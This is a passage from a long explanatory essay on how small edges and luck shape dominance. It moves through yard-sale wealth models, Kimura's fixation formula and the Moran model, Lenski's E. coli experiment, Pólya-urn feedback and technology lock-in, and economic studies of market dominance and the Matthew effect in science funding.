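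Suppose Anna and Ben have 50 coins each and toss a fair coin for 20% of the poorer player's wealth. If Anna wins, she has 60 and Ben has 40, so the next stake is 8 coins. If Ben wins that toss, he gets back only 8 of the 10 coins he lost. As his wealth falls, the stakes shrink and recovery takes longer. The Kelly fraction for a fair bet is zero, so any regular stake is too large. The poorer player also always stakes a bigger share of his wealth than the richer player does.

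*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one agent ends up with everything. The proof uses the sum of the squares of all the agents' shares of wealth. When two agents trade for an amount w, the expected sum rises by at least 2w². But the sum can never exceed 1, so the stakes must eventually shrink towards zero, which can happen only if all but one of the agents have almost nothing. Each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share of the wealth, as in a fair game with fixed stakes.

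Luck can still decide the outcome when one player is better. Suppose Anna wins 51% of the tosses. If the stake is less than 4% of the poorer player's wealth, her edge outweighs what she loses to swings in wealth, so she can recover whenever she falls behind and is practically certain to take everything in the end. With larger stakes, whoever falls far enough behind tends to stay there. If the players start with equal wealth, Anna takes everything about 70% of the time when the stake is 10%, and about 60% when it is 20%.

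Dominance therefore does not prove that the winner was better. Consider an observer who knows that either player might have the 51% edge. If one player takes everything at 20% stakes, the observer should put the odds that the winner was the better player at only 3 to 2. At 2% stakes, the observer could be almost certain. The final fortune is the same size in both cases, so to judge the winner's skill, the observer needs to know how much each side risked along the way.

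### When redistribution prevents dominance

Börgers and Greengard point out that a wealth tax shared out equally prevents one agent from owning everything, because every agent gets something back each round. But the guaranteed share may be very small. With 1,000 agents and a 1% tax, it is 0.001% of total wealth per agent.

The tax has to be higher if wealth also improves the odds. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, study a large population in which the richer agent in each pair is more likely to win, and the bias increases with the difference in wealth. Let ζ be the strength of this advantage and τ the tax rate, measured over the same period. An agent with a share c of all wealth gains about ζ × c × (1 − c) from its advantage, since it can win only what others still have, and pays a net tax of about τ × c. These are equal when

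c = 1 − τ/ζ.

If the tax rate τ is at least as large as the advantage ζ, no single agent can hold a significant share of total wealth for long. If ζ is twice τ, one agent ends up with half of all wealth, and if it is ten times τ, with 90%. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) shows that this share rises along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Without the tax, the curve is the same as the one for the leader's share when two rivals grow at different constant rates, with ζ in place of d.

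The gradual change above the threshold depends on how the advantage works. Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues had earlier given the richer agent the same bonus however small the wealth gap, and found a sudden jump to one agent owning everything. The outcome also depends on who can trade with whom. According to *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025), Börgers and Greengard have shown that when agents trade only with their neighbours in a network, several can stay rich, as long as no two of them are neighbours. Companies that dominate separate regional markets are in a similar position.

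Versions of the model match real economies fairly well. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) reports a remarkably good fit to American wealth data for a version that also allows debt. Boghosian and colleagues suggest that most countries are unequal enough to be above the threshold, while the few remaining hunter-gatherer societies are probably below it. They acknowledge that the model leaves out production and consumption. The fit is weak evidence that today's fortunes came from luck, because lasting differences in skill or saving would also concentrate wealth.

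## How a slightly fitter variant takes over a population

Population geneticists have calculated the effect of a small advantage since 1922, when Ronald Fisher worked on the survival of new mutations. Suppose a population always has 10,000 members, each with one copy of a certain gene, and a mutation in one member produces a variant whose carriers leave 1% more offspring on average. This advantage is the variant's selection coefficient, s = 0.01. The variant reaches fixation when every member carries it.

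Selection is the tendency of a fitter variant to spread. Genetic drift is random change in a variant's numbers, which happens because some individuals leave more offspring by chance. If 100 members of a population carry a variant that is 1% fitter, selection adds about one carrier in the next generation on average, while drift typically adds or removes about ten. Over many generations selection outweighs drift, just as a slightly better player's edge outweighs luck in a long series of card games.

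A new mutant may not last that long. It has a 36.4% chance of leaving no offspring, barely lower than the 36.8% chance for a member without the advantage.

### Kimura's formula

*On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) derives a general formula for the chance that a variant spreads to the whole population, or reaches fixation. If a variant with fitness advantage s has a share x of a population of N, selection raises that share by an average of s × x × (1 − x) per generation, and drift gives the change a variance of x × (1 − x)/N. Both quantities are small when the variant is very rare or nearly universal. Twice the average change divided by the variance is 2Ns, whatever x is.

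Because this ratio is constant, each small addition to the variant's starting share raises its chance of fixation by slightly less than the addition before it, in proportion to e^(−2Nsx). Adding up these contributions from zero to the starting share p, and dividing by their total from zero to one, gives

chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2Nsp))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Without an advantage, the chance is p. In species with two copies of each gene, such as humans, the 2 in both exponents becomes 4.

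### The Moran model is the gambler's ruin

The Moran model describes reproduction one birth at a time. At each step, one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member chosen at random. The number of carriers of the fitter variant changes only if the parent and the member it replaces are of different types. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, shows that if the variant's relative fitness advantage is s, a gain of one carrier is 1 + s times as likely as a loss, however many carriers there are.

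With s = 0.01, the variant therefore gains a carrier in 50.25% of the steps that change its number of carriers. This is Anna and Ben's game with carriers in place of coins. If the variant starts with i carriers, the gambler's ruin formula gives its chance of fixation as (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ), where r = 1/(1 + s). The main difference is that the pace varies, with a step 2,500 times as likely to change the number of carriers when half the population has the variant as when one member does.

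| Carriers at the start | Kimura's formula | Moran model | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 86% | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 5% |

The columns for Kimura's formula and the Moran model differ because luck plays a larger part in the Moran model. CSHL Press's *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele* shows that a lone mutant with advantage s has a chance of taking over of roughly 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is about 1 in the population that Kimura's formula describes here and about 2 in the Moran model, where some members die almost at once and others live to reproduce many times. Higher variance also reduced the value of an edge for Whelan's investor, who staked money on rare, large wins.

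A variant with a 1% advantage dies out 98% of the time when it starts with a single carrier, but it is almost certain to take over once 5% of the population has it. Each early carrier's family line has about a 2% chance of lasting, so with 100 carriers, the chance that at least one line lasts is 86%.

The number of carriers matters more than their share of the population. In Kimura's formula, a variant with a 1% advantage has an even chance of fixation once it has about 35 carriers, whether the population has 10,000 members or ten million. Most of the danger comes early, which is also why Ben's extra coins made almost no difference to Anna's chance of ruin.

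In very small populations, drift can overwhelm selection. In a population of 50, a lone mutant with a 1% advantage reaches fixation 3.1% of the time, compared with 2% for a mutant with no advantage and 1.2% for one with a 1% disadvantage. In a population of 10,000, a mutant with a 1% advantage is nearly 200 times as likely to reach fixation as one with no advantage, and a mutant with a 1% disadvantage almost never does.

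The result also depends on which individuals an offspring can replace. If offspring can replace only their parents' neighbours in a network, some networks strengthen the effect of a small advantage and others weaken it. *Amplifiers and Suppressors of Selection for the Moran Process on Undirected Graphs* (2016) studies these populations using a gambler's ruin model in which the amounts won and lost can vary from round to round.

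### How long fixation takes

Once the variant is established, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 1% per generation, much as the ratio between the sizes of two economies grows when their growth rates differ by one percentage point. At that rate, the variant takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, studied how long mutants that reach fixation take to do so. For a lone mutant in a large population, a good approximation is

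(2/s) × (ln(2Ns) + 0.58) generations,

or about 1,200 in this example. The variant has between 10% and 90% of the population for only about 440 of those generations. If the population were a thousand times larger, fixation would take only about twice as long, because the variant multiplies as it spreads. A variant with no advantage that happened to reach fixation among 10,000 members would need about 20,000 generations.

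The variant's advantage stays at 1%, but its gains grow because it has more carriers to reproduce, much as an investor who bets a fixed share of her wealth bets more after each win.

### Advantages that fade or fluctuate

A real advantage may not last for 1,200 generations, for example if the environment changes. In 1970 Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta studied mutants whose advantage decreases with time.

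Suppose the 1% advantage halves every 100 generations. In total, it multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by only about 4.2. A lone mutant's chance of fixation is then about 0.04%, compared with 2% for a permanent advantage. Even a variant that starts at 5% of the population reaches only about 18% by the time its advantage is gone. Its chance of fixation by drift is then about 18%, whereas with a permanent advantage fixation would be almost certain.

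If the advantage halves every 1,000 generations instead, a lone mutant still takes over about 1.8% of the time, because the variant becomes common before the advantage fades much. So a temporary advantage can permanently change the population if it lasts about as long as the takeover.

Fluctuations in a variant's advantage can hinder its spread as much as decay can. Kimura found that if the advantage varies between generations with mean s and variance V, and V is more than 2s, the variant can disappear even from a very large population in which it is already established. In his example, s is a tenth of V, and a variant that starts at 1% of the population reaches fixation only about 3% of the time.

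This happens for the same reason that Anna lost when she staked too much. While the variant is rare, swings in its advantage reduce its growth by about V/2 per generation. If the average advantage is 1%, this reduction outweighs it when the advantage typically varies by more than about 14 percentage points.

Ohta (1972), in *Fixation probability of a mutant influenced by random fluctuation of selection intensity*, measured how much fluctuation weakens an advantage by finding the constant advantage that would have the same effect. In a population of 25,000 with two gene copies each, a 1% average advantage that typically varies by 20 percentage points is about equivalent to a constant advantage of 0.01%. A variant that starts at 1% frequency would then have roughly a 10% chance of fixation, whereas a constant 1% advantage would make fixation nearly certain.

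These figures apply when changes in the environment affect all carriers at once. Ohta found that fluctuations have much less effect when they come from each carrier's other genes, because those genes vary from carrier to carrier and their effects average out across many carriers. The theory is also not fully settled. Narain and Pollak's *On the fixation probability of a gene under random fluctuations* cites a contrary result from 1973, in which variability raised a rare gene's chance of fixation.

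### Rival improvements

During the hundreds of generations a slightly fitter variant needs to take over, other members of the population may also acquire useful mutations. If they reproduce asexually, as bacteria mostly do, improvements that arise in separate lineages cannot combine, so the lineages compete. Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski modelled this process, called clonal interference, in 1998.

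Suppose that one birth in a million produces a mutant with a 3% advantage. In a population of 10,000, about 12 such mutants arise during the 1,200 generations that the 1% variant needs to take over. Each has about a 6% chance of surviving its risky early period, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one does. If that mutant comes from a member without the 1% variant, its descendants will probably displace the variant. In a population of ten million, ten such mutants arise every generation, and one survives about every two generations. A small advantage is therefore less vulnerable to drift in a larger population but faces more competition from larger advantages.

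A lineage with the smaller improvement can still win if it acquires further improvements. *The speed of evolution and maintenance of variation in asexual populations* (Desai, Fisher and Murray, 2007) criticizes some models of clonal interference for assuming that the important mutations reach fixation one at a time. When several useful mutations can accumulate in the same lineage, the size of the first one is a poor guide to which lineage will win.

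### Advantages that shrink as a variant spreads

A variant may do well partly because it is rare. For example, its carriers may eat a food that the rest of the population leaves alone, and that food becomes scarcer as they multiply. Suppose the variant's advantage is 1% when it is very rare and falls by 0.02 percentage points for each 1% of the population that carries it. The advantage reaches zero when half the population carries the variant. Above that share the variant is at a disadvantage, so selection pushes it back towards half.

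A larger starting advantage raises this balance point but doesn't necessarily remove it. If the advantage starts at 1.5%, the variant settles at 75% of the population. It takes over completely only if the advantage starts at 2% or more.

Modern coexistence theory in ecology applies the same reasoning to species. Two species coexist stably if each can recover after becoming rare, which requires each to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. Separate food sources can have this effect, and so can predators that concentrate on whichever prey is common. Making the species more equal in overall fitness helps them coexist, but without such an effect the slightly fitter species still displaces the other, only more slowly.

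### The long-term experiment with *E. coli*

Richard Lenski began the best-known test of these ideas in 1988, when he started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The populations have now passed 77,000 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive to compete directly with their descendants.

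To measure fitness, the researchers put two strains in the same flask and divide one's growth rate by the other's. A harmless genetic marker makes their colonies different colours on a plate. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) uses more than 1,100 of these competitions to compare nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. It leaves out the other three because the standard test no longer worked on them. One of those three populations had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that neither the ancestor nor any other population could use.

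Average fitness rose in all nine populations in both intervals, by a total of 5.1%. An earlier analysis had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One, which levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, predicted a rise of only 1.3%. The other, which slows but has no upper limit, predicted 3.9%, much closer to the result. It also predicts that fitness will be 1.72 times the ancestor's by generation 60,000.

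The unlimited curve slows down sharply. It predicts that fitness rises about 26% in the first 2,000 generations but does not reach twice the ancestor's level until about generation 286,000, more than a century after the experiment began. Gains slow partly because useful mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already fitter.

This slowdown also reduces the advantage of being ahead. On the same curve, a population 10,000 generations behind another would be about 6% less fit when the leader reached generation 20,000, but only 1.7% less fit when the leader reached 60,000. If the two were put in the same flask and the gap stayed constant, even the smaller gap would take the fitter bacteria from 1% of the mixture to 99% in about four months, compared with one month for the larger gap.

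A 70% gain in fitness refers to performance in competition. If the evolved bacteria multiply a hundredfold while sharing a flask with the ancestor, the ancestor multiplies only about fifteenfold. The figure is easy to misunderstand. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that Wikipedia had described the evolved bacteria as growing about 70% faster than the ancestor, although they yielded fewer, larger cells when grown separately.

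Kokko also describes a population that cannot grow, with a million members of an old type and a million of a new one. The new type rises to about 1.26 million while the old type falls to 0.74 million, so the new type has done 1.7 times as well as the old. Once the new type has replaced the old, each of its members leaves one surviving offspring on average, as members of the old type did before the new one appeared.

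### Lineages that coexist

Mutations did not always spread through a whole population. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations every 500 generations. According to *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, nine of the twelve show prominent clonal interference. In some populations, separate lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations took over within each lineage. If they had competed for exactly the same resources, one should have displaced the other much sooner. The lineages probably affect each other's environment in ways that help whichever is rarer.

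Researchers discovered the best-studied pair of coexisting types by accident, because one type (L) forms large colonies and the other (S) forms small ones. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that both kept evolving for more than 14,000 generations without a third strain replacing them. When researchers isolated one type from such a pair and let it evolve alone, it consistently split into two types again.

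Le Gac and colleagues, in *Ecological and evolutionary dynamics of coexisting lineages*, found that over more than 30,000 generations of coexistence, L increasingly used resources that S had relied on. When L and S bacteria came from the same generation, each generally still did better when rare, so L could take over more of these resources without eliminating S.

It is unclear how common such coexistence is. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* found widespread clonal interference but questioned whether stable coexistence is a general result. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found no coexisting lineages in an experiment of about 3,000 generations. This is weak evidence against coexistence, because new coexisting lineages took an average of about 16,000 generations to emerge in Lenski's experiment.

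### The Red Queen

A species' competitors, predators and parasites evolve too. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*). An old group was as likely to die out as a younger group of the same kind. If past success had made later success more likely, the older groups should have been less likely to die out.

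To explain this, Van Valen proposed that every improvement in one species makes life harder for the species around it, which improve in turn, so none gains a lasting advantage. He named the idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run to stay in the same place. According to the encyclopedia article *Red Queen hypothesis*, Van Valen saw this as a zero-sum game. However, the fossil pattern does not establish his explanation, because random changes in climate or geography could also make extinction equally likely at any age.

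### From genes to firms and states

Some of these results should carry over to firms and states. A newcomer with a small edge faces most of its danger early, a temporary edge must last about as long as the takeover, and rivals can coexist if they rely on different customers or resources. The formulas carry over less well. A variant with a hundred carriers has a hundred partly independent chances to survive, but a large firm may depend on one product or one group of managers, so bad luck can still ruin it. Bacteria in Lenski's flasks have to wait for a useful mutation to arise in their own lineage, while a firm can copy a rival's invention and a state can form an alliance against a rising power. In Kimura's basic formula, s stays constant as the variant spreads, but a firm that gains customers may earn more to spend on research and so increase its edge.

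## When winning makes the next win more likely

In the gambler's ruin, past wins don't change a player's chance of winning the next round, but many real competitors become more likely to win because they have won before. Buyers may prefer a phone that runs the apps their friends use, and an aircraft manufacturer may learn to build planes more cheaply as it sells more of them. How much a small edge can help such a competitor depends on how strong this feedback is.

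### The strength of feedback

Suppose Anna and Ben open rival shops. Each new customer chooses one of them, and the odds that the customer chooses Anna are

w × (x/(1 − x))^γ to 1.

Here x is Anna's share of the existing customers, w is her edge, and γ is the strength of the feedback. When the shops are the same size, her odds of getting the next customer are w, so an edge of 1.05 gives her a 51.2% chance. Past sales make no difference if γ is 0, but if γ is 1, having twice as many customers as Ben doubles her odds.

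Let R be the ratio of Anna's customers to Ben's, x/(1 − x). New customers choose the shops in the ratio w × R^γ. If this is higher than R, new customers favour Anna more than existing customers do, and R rises. If it is lower, R falls. R stays the same only when R = w × R^γ, which gives

R = w^(1/(1 − γ)).

When γ is below 1, R approaches this value whether it starts above or below it, so in the long run it doesn't matter who had more customers at the start. The log gap settles at (ln w)/(1 − γ). Anna's edge alone would produce a log gap of ln w, so feedback multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99.

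| Strength of feedback (γ) | Long-run result if Anna's edge is 1.05, leaving out luck |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anna has 1.05 customers for each of Ben's (51%) |
| 0.5 | 1.10 for each of Ben's (52%) |
| 0.9 | 1.63 for each of Ben's (62%) |
| 0.99 | About 130 for each of Ben's (99%) |
| 1 | Anna's share approaches 100% |
| 1.1 | Ben takes everything if he starts with more than 62% |
| 1.5 | Ben takes everything if he starts with more than 52.4% |
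| 2 | Ben takes everything if he starts with more than 51.2% |

Almost all the change in Anna's final market share happens when γ is close to 1. An economist who estimated γ to be between 0.91 and 0.99 could not tell whether she would end up with 63% of the market or 99%.

The long-run outcome can also take an extremely long time to arrive. If customers never leave the shop they first chose, each new customer changes the ratio less than the one before. With γ at 1, the market would have to grow about 1.6 million times larger before Anna's share rose from 50% to 67%. If every customer chooses again each year, R grows by 5% a year instead, and her share reaches 67% after about 14 years. So the same feedback can matter a great deal in a market with yearly subscriptions but hardly at all in one where people buy once.

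### When an early lead beats a better rival

Above γ = 1, the shops would still stay in balance at one ratio of customers, but any departure from it now grows. If Ben starts far enough ahead, his size attracts so many customers that Anna's better shop cannot make up the difference. Stronger feedback reduces the head start he needs. When γ is 2, having 1.05 customers for each of Anna's is just enough to cancel her edge.

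Luck can give Ben this head start, especially when both shops are new. Suppose γ is 2. If each shop begins with one customer, Anna eventually takes the whole market only about 52% of the time. Her chance rises to about 72% if each begins with 100 customers, and to about 97% with 1,000. As with the coins in the gambler's ruin, a small edge helps a competitor much more if it can absorb early bad luck.

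Mathematicians study this kind of feedback with urns. In the original version, by Eggenberger and Pólya, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. This is the shop model with γ at 1 and no edge. If the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies a much wider class of urns that includes the shop model.

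They explain why γ = 1 is the dividing line by imagining that each shop gains customers on its own clock, and that a shop with k customers waits an average of 1/k^γ days for the next one. The order in which the shops gain customers has the same probabilities as before. If γ is 2, the average waits are 1 day, 1/4 of a day, 1/9 of a day and so on, which add up to about 1.6 days. Each clock would therefore reach an infinite number of customers in a finite time, and the shop that gets there first wins every customer from some point on. If γ is 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose total grows without limit. Both shops then keep gaining customers for ever, even if one shop's share shrinks towards zero.

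A competitor's edge may also be stronger feedback, represented by a higher γ. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a theorem about rivals whose values of γ differ but are both above 1. Suppose Ben has a million customers and a γ of 1.5, while Anna has 600 customers and a γ of 2. At first she attracts only about one new customer in 2,800. But a given percentage gain in customers improves her odds more than the same percentage gain improves his, so she will almost certainly take over the market, though not until Ben has about 36 million customers.

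Such a change may come with little warning. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines the unusual cases in which one side takes over very late. In these cases, if the eventual winner has much stronger feedback than the loser, the loser typically wins most of the early contests and then abruptly stops winning.

### Technologies that lock in

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. His 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that random events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to dislodge it.

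An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where people have just started driving and don't prefer either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to choose one side, everyone else has to follow. In Arthur's main model, half of all adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more useful with every adoption. If A gets far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user.

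Before that point, A's lead rises or falls by one with each adopter, so the model is a gambler's ruin. Suppose a lead of ten adoptions is enough to change people's minds. If adopters are evenly split, each technology has an even chance of taking the market, and one does so after about 100 adoptions on average. If 51% of adopters prefer A, A wins about 60% of the time, the same as Anna's chance when she and Ben start with ten coins each.

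The better technology can lose even if everyone has the same tastes. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 at first and would gain 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and everyone after that chooses A too. After four adoptions A is worth 14, but B would have been worth 16 if those four people had chosen it instead. A subsidy of more than 6 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, and the amount needed rises by 1 with every adoption of A.

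Arthur's model leaves out several ways of escaping lock-in. Nobody owns the technologies, so no company can sell B at a loss until it catches up, and adopters cannot wait to see which technology improves. However, the 1989 paper finds that lock-in can become more likely when people try to predict what later adopters will choose. Some technologies instead get more expensive as they spread. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. When both technologies have diminishing returns like this, they share the market in predictable proportions.

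### Whether leaders invest more

Customers and adopters in these models respond to size automatically, but a firm has to decide whether to spend money on extending its lead. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) distinguishes weak increasing dominance, in which leading firms invest more than their rivals, from strong increasing dominance, in which they also gain market share.

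Leaders often have more to gain by investing because they sell more. If one firm sells 60 million units a year and its rival sells 40 million, a process that saves $1 per unit is worth $60 million a year to the first and $40 million to the second. If the process costs $50 million a year, only the leader will buy it. Athey and Schmutzler show that leaders invest more when four conditions hold:

- when one firm invests more, its rivals gain less by investing
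- the stronger a firm's rivals already are, the less it gains by investing
- the stronger a firm already is, the more it gains by investing
- investment doesn't cost leaders much more than it costs other firms.

Many standard models of competition meet these conditions. The result holds for any number of firms, provided they differ only in how far ahead they are. It also holds when firms care only about current profits or commit to investment plans in advance.

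A leader can invest more than its rival and still lose market share. Suppose the leader has 60 customers and its rival 40, and both spend money to attract people who have never bought the product. If the leader wins 12 of them and its rival wins 10, the leader's share falls from 60% to 59%. Athey and Schmutzler therefore expect a leader's extra spending to increase its share more reliably in industries where investment, such as advertising, mainly takes customers from rivals. If advantages wear off quickly, market shares can become equal even while the leader outspends everyone.

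They name two main exceptions to weak increasing dominance. One is that the leader's investment may achieve less than its rival's, because the leader may have already made the easy improvements or a radical invention may make its past progress irrelevant. Suppose the larger firm in the example makes each unit for $80 and the smaller one for $100, and a new process would cut the cost to $60 for either. The process would save the leader $1.2 billion a year and its rival $1.6 billion, so the rival has more reason to pay for it.

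The other exception concerns patient firms. A firm that cares about distant profits may invest partly to influence what its rivals do later, and with three or more firms this influence can work against the leader. For example, if the leader's investment discourages one rival, another may see an opportunity and invest more. Athey and Schmutzler's four conditions then no longer guarantee that the leader invests more, although it still may.

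A large customer base can also discourage a leader from cutting its price. Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer modelled markets in which customers find it costly to switch suppliers. A firm with many loyal customers would lose revenue from all of them by cutting its price, so it keeps its price higher and leaves more of the new customers to its smaller rival. The leader's share then tends to shrink.

### What each side has at stake

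Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers asked in 1993 whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink. In their model, each firm's profits depend on the size of the gap. One force affecting the gap is how much each firm has at stake. Suppose two level firms earn $4 million each, while a leader earns $7 million and its follower $2 million. If the follower catches up, the leader loses $3 million and the follower gains only $2 million, so the leader has a stronger incentive to stay ahead than the follower has to catch up. The $1 million difference is also how much more the two firms earn in total when one of them leads.

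If the level firms competed less fiercely and earned $5 million each, catching up would be worth $3 million to the follower and cost the leader only $2 million, so the follower would have more reason to compete than the leader. Increasing dominance is therefore more likely in industries where close competition destroys most of the profit.

In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) study two firms that set prices for a series of buyers, where each sale lowers the seller's future costs. They use "increasing dominance" to mean that the leader is more likely than its rival to make the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" to mean that the leader's chance also rises with the length of its lead. They prove that both occur if the firms care very little or a great deal about the future.

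Between those extremes, the result can fail. Athey and Schmutzler describe the leader's advantage in this model as always growing, but Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which neither form of dominance occurs. In these examples, a firm reaches its lowest cost after two sales, so a leader that has made both has nothing more to learn, while its rival can still learn from a sale.

Cabral and Riordan also found that when the leader's chance of winning rises with its lead, being able to learn leaves the firms worse off but society better off. This is probably because each firm gives up much of the benefit by charging low prices to try to get ahead.

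*The economics of predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2012) separates two motives for such low prices, which are to gain experience and to stop a rival from gaining it. In the paper's model, firms can also leave the market, and the same costs and demand often allow several outcomes. Firms that expect a price war to drive a rival out have a reason to start one, and it may well work, whereas both firms may survive if they expect milder competition. The technology alone therefore doesn't determine whether a small lead grows.

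### Laggards who give up or gamble

A leader can pull away without investing more if its rival stops trying. In the model by Deng and colleagues, this can happen even between equally able players once one is far enough ahead. *How success breeds success* (2022) tested the idea with a laboratory competition in which chance helped determine the early winners. Those winners were more likely to win later. The usual explanation is that trailing players calculate that further effort is not worthwhile, but when the researchers removed the strategic features of the competition, they found that this did not account for the effect. An early win may instead change people's motivation or confidence.

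Other laggards take bigger risks. Luís Cabral's *Increasing Dominance with No Efficiency Effect* (2002) starts from the observation that a follower cannot overtake a leader by doing the same things. According to Athey and Schmutzler, the leader in Cabral's theory prefers research likely to succeed or fail together with its rival's, while the follower prefers independent research that might let it leap ahead.

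For example, suppose one approach to a problem works 60% of the time and another 40%, and each success moves a firm one step forward. If both firms choose the better approach and it works for both or neither, the gap never changes. If the follower switches to the worse approach, it gains a step on the leader 16% of the time and loses a step 36% of the time. Switching widens the gap on average, but it can be a sensible gamble if drawing level is worth much more than avoiding a larger defeat. Bold play gives an underdog in the gambler's ruin its best chance for similar reasons. Here, though, the follower's gamble can turn a lucky lead into a lasting one, even if the two firms are equally good at research.

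Whether the gamble can pay off depends on how technology advances. In 1997 Aghion, Harris and Vickers studied step-by-step innovation, in which a follower has to catch up before it can overtake. A firm three steps behind needs three more successes than the leader to draw level. Even if each firm is equally likely to make the next advance, the follower has only a one-in-eight chance of making the next three. If a single breakthrough can instead replace all earlier technology, one success may put the follower in front.

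### Success that researchers gave out by chance

Feedback is hard to measure from ordinary records of wins, as Heckman's urns illustrate. Several teams have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which people or products received early success.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 14,341 people a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this group at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so the same market developed eight times. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly and then with the most popular songs first.

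In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the list put popular songs at the top. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

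In an experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* went further by showing false download counts that reversed the true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole. This suggests that feedback is not strong enough to make every early lead permanent.

The music markets were artificial, and participants had nothing at stake. Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues ran similar experiments on four real websites. They gave some projects, reviews, editors or petitions an early success and compared them with others that got none (quoted in Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*).

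| Website | What the researchers gave | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (200 new projects) | A donation | 39% received a later donation | 70% |
| Epinions (305 new reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 later positive ratings | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia (521 leading editors) | An award | 31% received another award | 40% |
| Change.org (200 new petitions) | Twelve signatures | 52% received a later signature | 66% |

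The Wikipedia and Change.org percentages come from Time's *This is what actually predicts success*. On Kickstarter, the average number of later donations rose from 1.11 to 2.49. Petitions with the extra signatures attracted an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

### Scientists just above and below a cutoff

The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of past success in science to bring more success. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs and funds everyone above a certain score. Close to the cutoff, this is nearly the same as awarding grants at random. The lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers had almost identical scores, so any large difference in their later careers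 is probably due to the grant.

About 26% of the narrow winners later won the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Excluding the original €250,000 grant, the winners had received an average of €40,000 more in later funding after four years and about €180,000 more after eight. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years later (28% compared with 19%). Applicants ranked next to each other on the same side of the cutoff did not differ significantly in later funding.

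Bol and colleagues found no jump in post-award publications or citations at the cutoff, so the winners did not pull ahead by doing noticeably better science. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to keep competing. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Of those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, the missing applications account for about a third of the gap. This is also the part of the gap that a funding agency could reduce most cheaply, and Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close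 they came.

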